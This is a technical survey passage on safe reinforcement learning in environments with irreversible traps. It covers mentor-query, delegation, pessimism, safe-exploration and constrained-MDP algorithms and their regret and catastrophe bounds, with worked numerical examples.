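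Suppose a delivery robot runs for 1,000 rounds and earns nothing on the first, whatever it does. The mentor uses that round to drive to a warehouse, where it earns 1 on every later round. The agent does the same with 99% probability but otherwise drives into a ravine, where it can earn nothing from then on. Its action-based regret is zero, because the mentor's actions would earn no more than the agent's on the first round or in the ravine. Its state-based regret is 0.01 × 999 = 9.99, which is its entire expected loss relative to the mentor. With R = 0.01, the upper bound of (T + 1) · R is 10.01, which is almost exact here.

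In general, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of at most R in where the agent is can reduce the reward by at most R per round, or T · R in total. Action-based regret adds at most another R if similar states also have similar rewards. Without that assumption, it adds at most the number of deviations, because each deviation immediately reduces the reward by at most 1.

### What the final theorem guarantees

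For states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Regret and queries then both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. If the class has only finite VC dimension, the next state must be smooth, whatever the action.
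- Local generalization holds for transitions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance x, the probability of reaching any given set of next states changes by at most L · x.
- The agent observes its state fully and measures distances exactly. The states lie in a bounded region, and the number of actions is finite.

The rewards can follow any pattern between 0 and 1, and the agent doesn't need to observe them. It never uses them, so it can't discover that it could do better than its mentor.

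If L = 1, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the same figure is an upper bound on the total excess risk, the average reward lost per round, and the share of rounds with a query.

| Dimensions of the state | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds | 1 trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 28% |

The excess risk is subconstant, but regret in reward is only sublinear, because an agent that enters a trap early loses reward on every remaining round. In one dimension, as the number of rounds grows from a million to a trillion, the bound on excess risk falls from 3.2% to 0.1%, while the bound on lost reward rises from about 32,000 to a billion.

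A sublinear limit on lost reward does little to prevent traps late in the run. An agent that always drove off a cliff 1,000 rounds before the end of a million-round run would lose at most 1,000 units of reward, well within the limit. The bound on where the agent can be rules this out, because an agent can't leave a trap, and so its chance of being in one at the end equals its chance of ever having entered one. That chance exceeds the mentor's by at most R, which goes to zero as the planned horizon grows. The agent therefore keeps the subconstant guarantee for traps, even though its guarantee for reward is only sublinear.

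All this requires fixing the horizon in advance. Suppose the mentor never enters a trap, and an agent with no planned horizon has a 1% chance of being in one by round 1,000. That chance can't fall later. If the agent earns nothing in the trap and the mentor earns 1 per round, the agent loses on average about 1% of the mentor's total reward however long it runs, so its regret is linear. An agent that restarts with ever longer horizons can keep its lifetime chance of entering a trap small but can't make it shrink to zero.

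Local generalization is also a stronger assumption for transitions than for risk. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on either side with equal safety. Copying the wrong side adds no risk, but it completely changes where the robot ends up. If the mentor goes left from one spot and right from another a millimetre away, L must be at least 1,000 per metre. If such spots can be arbitrarily close together, no L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail when states record only physical position, and again rely on a richer encoding.

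### Asking for rollouts

An agent can also request a rollout, a record of what happens when someone follows the agent's own plan, instead of asking what a mentor would do. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that requests rollouts only when it needs them. In a large class of environments with traps, its regret after T rounds is on the order of √T, and the rollouts contain only on the order of ln T steps in total. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of about 1,000 and require about 14 rollout steps.

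These growth rates are far better than those for asking a mentor, but they don't hold in every environment. Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bound depends on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an action can be, which makes the bound linear in the worst case. The guarantee also limits lost reward rather than directly limiting the number of traps. Rollouts suit an agent with an accurate simulator, where a mistake does no harm. Without one, rollouts require carrying out plans in the real environment, where they may be fatal.

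### Delegating to a safe but mediocre advisor

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand a decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must take a best long-term action with probability above some ε. In an environment where no action destroys long-term value, even an advisor who acts at random can meet both conditions, so an agent that always delegates may earn very little.

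The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it, and the numbers of states and actions are finite. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability. For a fixed number of rounds, follow the policy that would be best if it were true.
2. Before each action, check that the advisor might take it in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If not, delegate.
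3. After each round, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the real advisor might take, so it can't enter a trap. It risks entering one only if it discards the true hypothesis. It must keep at least one of the N hypotheses, so it can discard at most N − 1, and each one it discards has a probability below η of being true. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the chance of ever entering a trap is therefore below 0.9%, averaged over which hypothesis is true.

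The number of delegations is limited because each one provides information. When the agent rejects its own proposed action, some hypotheses say the advisor might take that action and others say it never would, so watching the advisor helps distinguish between them. Kosoy shows that the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(η · ε), even if the agent runs forever. In the example, with ε = 0.1, this bound is about 23,000. Lowering η to 0.0001 reduces the chance of a trap to 0.09% but raises the bound to about 230,000.

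Kosoy measures reward with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes the agent plan about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. With a suitable η, the bound on average discounted regret shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations, which holds with high probability, grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a planning horizon of 100 million rounds, the bounds are 1% and 100, ignoring constants. But both also grow at least as fast as N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, this multiplies them by at least 1,000, so the regret bound no longer guarantees anything at this horizon.

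Plaut and colleagues object that Kosoy's result doesn't show average regret per round going to zero over time. Their own agent also has to plan for a particular horizon, so Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses seems the more important difference. With that list, one observation of the advisor can establish what is safe in many distant states, whereas a familiarity check has to cover the state space piece by piece. But someone has to write down a short list that contains the truth about both the environment and the advisor.

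### Pessimism about events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list. It can include every world that a computer program could simulate, and what happens next may depend on the entire past. Their agent starts with a probability for each world-model and for each of a list of models of the mentor. A number β sets how pessimistic it is. With β = 0.95, it does the following on each round:

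1. Keep the most probable world-models, just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed 95%.
2. For each policy, calculate the expected discounted reward in the worst of these worlds. Select the policy whose worst case is best.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their probabilities, and calculate what the mentor would earn there. Let the mentor act if this exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

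The safety guarantee limits the chance that the agent, acting on its own, ever causes a given event, such as a fire, for the first time. The agent's list of models includes one that matches the true world until the first fire, after which reward stops forever. Before the first fire, no observation can distinguish this model from the true world. As long as the agent keeps this model among its most probable ones, any action that starts a fire has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or lets the mentor act.

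The agent could drop the copy if misleading observations made both the true world and the copy look improbable. The chance that the true world's probability ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that the agent causes the first fire with a probability of at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial probability. If w is one in a million, β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 1% limit requires β = 0.99999999. The designers can raise w by letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period, which makes the true world more probable.

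This limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, and the designers don't need to describe the event or even know about it. The only requirement is that a computer can check for the event within the time and memory limits that define the list of worlds. Cohen and Hutter also see an advantage in having the mentor act instead of watching for danger. A person might never stumble into a complicated sequence of fatal actions, but might still fail to recognise such a sequence when an agent begins it.

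However, the guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor starts a fire and reward continues, the gloomy copy is wrong, and the theorem no longer limits how many fires the agent causes. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown disaster will probably avoid equally simple beneficial events too, unless the mentor causes them first.

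The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads in more than half of all rounds, whatever the value of β.

More generally, they prove that the agent's expected future reward is eventually at least as high as what the mentor's policy would earn from the same point. This comparison has the same weakness as the episodic measures, because an agent already in a trap can pass it. Only the guarantee about unprecedented events helps keep the agent out of traps, and it covers only traps that nobody has entered before.

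Running the agent exactly is feasible only with very simple lists of worlds. With probability 1, its chance of asking the mentor falls to zero, so the share of rounds on which it asks also falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for this decline, so the mentor can't know whether the agent will need frequent help for a thousand rounds or a trillion.

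## Learning safely with no one to ask

Liaw and Plaut point out that giving every AI system a mentor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. A learner can sometimes learn safely without one if it can survive a few failures, if it starts with a policy that it knows to be safe, or if it can tell how far a new input is from familiar ones. The guarantees for these three situations limit, respectively, the number of unsafe actions, the total by which the learner exceeds a cap on expected cost, and the sum of losses. Any of these limits may still allow many catastrophes.

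### Discarding machines that fail

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies a learner that can use any of N machines. Each machine fails with a fixed probability that the learner doesn't know. The learner's handicap is the number of times it uses an unsafe machine, whether or not the machine fails.

In the strict version, a machine counts as safe only if it never fails. The learner picks machines at random and discards each one at its first failure. A machine that fails 1% of the time lasts for 100 uses on average, so it adds 100 to the handicap but causes only one failure. With 20 unsafe machines, the learner has at most 20 failures, however long it runs, and it never discards a safe machine. This limit holds for catastrophes too, provided the learner can survive 20 of them.

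Few real machines never fail, so designers may settle for a requirement such as 90% safe uses. One failure then proves little. The learner instead uses a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The designers choose a slack, here two percentage points, and a tolerated error rate α, here 5%. After each use of a machine, the learner does the following:

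1. Calculate how probable the machine's record would be if it were safe 90% of the time, and how probable if it were safe 92% of the time.
2. Divide the first probability by the second.
3. Discard the machine permanently if the ratio has reached 1/α, which is 20.

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, and each safe use multiplies it by 0.90/0.92, or about 0.98. The learner therefore discards a machine after t uses if it has failed at least 12.2 + 0.09t times. After 100 uses, the threshold is 22 failures. The learner typically discards a machine that is safe only 80% of the time after about 115 uses and 23 failures. It takes 14 uses to discard a machine that fails every time.

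Machines just below the requirement take the longest to find. Castellano and colleagues limit the expected number of uses of such a machine to 1 + ln(1/α)/D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average use provides against the 92% hypothesis when the machine is safe 90% of the time. D is about 0.0025, so the limit is 1,184 uses. Their proof treats the final use as an average one, but it is always a failure, and correcting this raises the limit to about 1,271. With 20 unsafe machines, the expected handicap is at most about 25,400, even in an endless run.

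A learner looking for the best machine can't achieve this, because it has to keep returning to inferior machines, and the number of times it uses them grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Castellano and his co-authors argue that safety is easier to learn because the learner only has to recognise a bad machine, not measure exactly how good each one is.

### The safe machines it loses

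A machine that is safe at least 92% of the time has at most a 5% chance of ever being thrown out. Machines between 90% and 92% meet the requirement but don't have this guarantee. The ratio tends to rise for machines below about 91%, so the learner eventually discards all of those. Halving the slack to one percentage point protects more of the machines that meet the requirement, but raises the limit on uses of each unsafe machine to about 5,200.

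Simulations with 1,000 machines, whose safety ranged from 80% to 100%, showed the same trade-off. The handicap stopped growing once the learner had discarded every unsafe machine. A larger slack or error rate lowered the final handicap but made the learner discard more safe machines.

Even with a constant handicap, the number of failures can keep growing. A machine that is safe 92% of the time passes the relaxed test, yet it fails on 8% of uses for as long as the learner keeps using it. If each failure is a catastrophe, the test lowers the catastrophe rate but doesn't limit the total number.

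A stricter requirement reduces that rate but takes much longer to enforce. Suppose the designers allow one failure per million uses and set the slack at half that. With α still at 5%, the learner can't discard a machine before its fifth failure, and finding a borderline machine may take about 19 million uses on average.

### When the damage comes later

In a Markov decision process, an action can make damage unavoidable long before the damage happens. Suppose a robot steps onto an icy slope, slides for two rounds and falls off a cliff. The step does no damage, but after it the robot can't avoid the fall.

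Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, extend the strict version to such problems. They call an action in a given state unsafe if no later choices can rule out damage. The learner keeps a table, called a barrier function, that initially marks every combination of state and action as safe. On each round, it does the following:

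1. Pick a combination at random from those still marked safe, and try it.
2. Mark it unsafe if it causes damage.
3. Also mark it unsafe if it leads to a state where every action already has an unsafe mark.

On the icy slope, the learner first has to mark the actions at the cliff edge, then those higher up, and finally the step onto the ice. The lag L is the greatest number of steps that potential damage can take to appear. If there are K combinations and every possible transition has a probability of at least ρ, the learner needs on average at most (L + 1) · (K/ρ) · ln(K + 1) trials to find all the unsafe combinations.

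With 100 states, four actions and ρ = 0.1, the limit is about 48,000 trials for a lag of 1 and 264,000 for a lag of 10. The same limit applies to exposure, previously called the handicap.

The lag doesn't raise the limit on damage, however. The learner never repeats a combination that has caused damage, so 400 combinations can cause damage at most 400 times. The paper bounds only the exposure, but this stronger limit follows from the algorithm and holds in every run. The learner can mark an action unsafe without any further damage even when the action's effects appear later, as with the step onto the ice.

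The guarantee requires a learner that can try any action in any state, whatever happened before. That is possible in a simulator, or if someone carries the robot back up the cliff and repairs it, but not if the robot can't be repaired.

The barrier also allows no risk. If every trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of damage, the learner will eventually mark every action unsafe. Castellano and colleagues also consider allowing a fixed budget of damage per run, and they include the remaining budget in the state. This helps if the damage can stop, but a constant risk will exhaust any budget in an endless run.

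They tested the approach on a simulated robot in a walled square with an obstacle. The robot spent two million episodes learning the barrier. A learner using this barrier then reached a goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner reached it in 49 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison covers only the test runs, not the collisions from which the robot learned the barrier.

### Exploring within a safety margin

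A learner that already has a safe policy can stay within a cap on expected cost while it learns. Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of ten steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expected cost of a trip is capped at 1. The robot starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is 0.5 per trip, which leaves a slack of 0.5.

If the robot follows an untested policy with probability q and the baseline otherwise, its expected cost is at most 0.5(1 − q) + 10q, because no trip can cost more than 10. This bound stays within the cap if q is at most 0.5/9.5, or about 5.3%. The robot can therefore explore on about one trip in 19 without knowing anything about the new policy.

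*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of mixture. As data come in, the learner replaces the worst possible cost with a cautious estimate of the new policy's cost. Once that estimate falls from 10 to 2, the robot can explore on a third of its trips, and once it reaches 1, the robot no longer needs the baseline. With high probability, the learner stays within the cap in every episode. Its regret grows like √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary changes the losses the learner is trying to minimise. The costs that count towards the cap must come from a fixed distribution.

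In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the learner starts by using only the baseline policy. Once its estimates are precise enough, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose cost would meet the cap even on a pessimistic estimate. This also gives zero violations with high probability and regret on the order of √T, but only if the rewards don't change adversarially.

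Both methods work less well as the slack shrinks. The table shows the largest share of trips on which the mixing method lets the robot try a completely unknown policy. The last column gives the limit Liu and colleagues prove on the number of baseline-only trips, for ten states and two actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Baseline's expected cost | Slack | Share of trips for exploring | Limit on baseline-only trips |
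|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 80 million |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 2 billion |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.11% | 200 billion |

With less slack, the robot gets fewer chances to learn about better policies, so it spends longer on inferior ones. For small slack, the main term of Liu et al.'s regret bound grows like 1/slack, while Stradi et al.'s bound grows like 1/slack².

Better algorithms can't remove this dependence entirely. Stradi and colleagues prove that if a learner's total violation grows more slowly than √T on one problem, its regret on some other problem is at least on the order of √T/ρ, where ρ is the largest slack that any policy achieves.

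If a safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know one, it can search for one first. Stradi and colleagues' learner accepts violations during the search, then uses the policy it finds as a baseline. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but that constant grows like 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the slack, so halving the slack multiplies the constant by 16. Liu and colleagues also prove a constant limit for this case, but they let trips below the cap offset trips above it.

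### Why the margin can't be zero

If safety means keeping expected cost under a cap, never violating the cap guarantees zero catastrophes only when the cap is zero. Since costs can't be negative, no baseline policy could have an expected cost below zero, so the robot would have no slack for exploring.

Lowering the cap over time, for example to 0.01/k² on episode k, doesn't help much either. If an untested policy might always cause a catastrophe, the mixing rule lets the learner try it on episode k with probability at most 0.01/k². These probabilities add up to less than 0.017 over all episodes, so the learner has more than a 98% chance of never trying the policy.

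The calculation assumes that the learner can infer nothing about the untested policy from the baseline's episodes. If the two policies share most of their actions, the learner may be able to confirm that the new one is safe before trying it. Otherwise, it can find out only by trying the policy, like an apple taster who must not taste a single rotten apple.

### Committing or abstaining when losses have no limit

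The delivery robot could explore on 5.3% of its trips because it could lose at most 10 on any trip. If its losses had no limit, no fixed chance of exploring would be small enough. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that faces unlimited losses but starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. On each round, the learner sees an input and either commits, meaning it follows the policy, or abstains. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, and it sees a noisy version of the result.

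Each input is a point in n-dimensional space. The origin represents the most familiar situation, where committing is worthwhile, and distance from it measures unfamiliarity. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. This limit resembles local generalization, but the learner has no mentor to copy and must find out for itself where committing is safe.

The first of two impossibility results concerns a learner that always commits on the first round, much as standard bandit algorithms try every action once. Suppose committing earns 1 minus the distance from the origin. The distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Abstaining would earn 0, so the learner's regret on the first round is 1, 3, 7 and so on. The expected regret is

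1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 3 + 1/8 · 7 + … = 1/2 + 3/4 + 7/8 + …

The terms approach 1, so the sum is infinite. Later rounds can't reduce it, because regret compares each action with the best one for that input and so is never negative. The same argument works for any input distribution with an infinite average distance, since the first round's regret is at least L times the distance, minus 1. Committing with a fixed positive probability instead of always committing doesn't help, because any positive fraction of an infinite expectation is still infinite.

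In any single run, the loss on the first round is finite, and half the time it is only 1. The expected loss is infinite because of very rare, very distant inputs. The learner sees the input before it acts, so it could avoid this risk by abstaining whenever the distance is large.

However, caution isn't enough if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all T inputs are at distance T from the origin, and consider two possible worlds: one where committing always earns 1, and another where it earns 1 − LT at that distance. Both worlds satisfy the assumption about similar inputs, and the learner can't tell them apart until it commits.

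Let q be the probability that the learner ever commits if it has seen only abstentions so far. This probability is the same in both worlds. In the bad world, the first commitment incurs a loss of LT − 1, so expected regret is at least q(LT − 1). In the good world, a learner that never commits misses a reward of 1 in every round, so expected regret is at least (1 − q)T.

The larger of these two values is at least their average, which is half of a weighted average of LT − 1 and T. A weighted average is never below its smaller term, so in at least one world the expected regret is at least half the smaller of LT − 1 and T. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 499.5. No learner can therefore guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added option to stay out, which means giving up Heaven.

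### The trusted region

The inputs in the second proof move further away as the horizon grows. If they instead come independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret:

1. Always abstain on inputs outside a trusted region, which extends to a distance of about ln T from the origin.
2. Divide the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. In each cube, keep the average of the rewards from committing there. Add a margin for noise and another for variation within the cube.
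4. If the total is negative, abstain in that cube from then on. Otherwise, commit.

For a million rounds in one dimension, the trusted region extends 13.8 in each direction, and about 2,760 intervals of length 0.01 cover it. With L = 1, a single commitment can lose at most about 14. Inside the region, the learner commits in every interval until the evidence shows harm; it is cautious elsewhere.

The learner stops sooner when committing does more harm. If committing loses 1 on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard constant in Hoeffding's inequality implies that the learner typically commits about 115 times before it stops. Near the edge of the region, where a commitment may lose 12 or more, it usually stops after one.

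Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers rewards that the learner may miss outside it. Both grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution, but the bound becomes useful only in very long runs. In one dimension and ignoring constants, the first term is 1.9 million for a million rounds, although a learner that always abstains loses at most a million. For a trillion rounds, it is about 8% of T. More dimensions make the bound weaker still.

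They also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds with one-dimensional inputs. The inputs followed either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values. The reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 minus the distance. For comparison, they tested a learner that always commits, one that always abstains, and a standard bandit algorithm without special caution.

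When committing always earned 1, both the cautious algorithm and the standard one did well. With Cauchy inputs, about 4.8% of inputs fall outside the trusted region over 500,000 rounds, so the cautious algorithm gives up about 24,000 in reward. When committing earned 1 minus the distance, the standard algorithm still did well with normal inputs, because very distant inputs almost never appeared. With Cauchy inputs, its regret was enormous, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

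If 500,000 inputs are drawn from a Cauchy distribution, the most distant typically lies about 459,000 from the origin. The total reward available in the run is about 140,000, and committing on that input would lose more than three times as much. The cautious learner never risks more than about 12 on one action.

The guarantee still limits the total loss, not the number of catastrophes. If a loss of 1 means a death, the learner may cause more than 100 deaths in a single interval before it stops committing there. The trusted region also grows with the horizon T, so the learner takes larger risks when it expects a longer run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T. For example, a loss of 1,000 cancels everything that a run of 1,000 rounds could earn, but only a thousandth of what a million rounds could.

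They suggest that later algorithms could expand the trusted region around places where committing has proved beneficial. A learner could use this idea to avoid harmful commitments altogether if it knew the reward for committing at the origin. If L = 1 and that reward is 0.5, committing can't be harmful within a distance of 0.5. If repeated trials at a distance of 0.4 then showed a reward of at least 0.3, the learner could safely go as far as 0.7 in that direction. Noise would leave a small chance of error, which more trials could reduce. But the learner could never cross a harmful region to reach good inputs on the other side.
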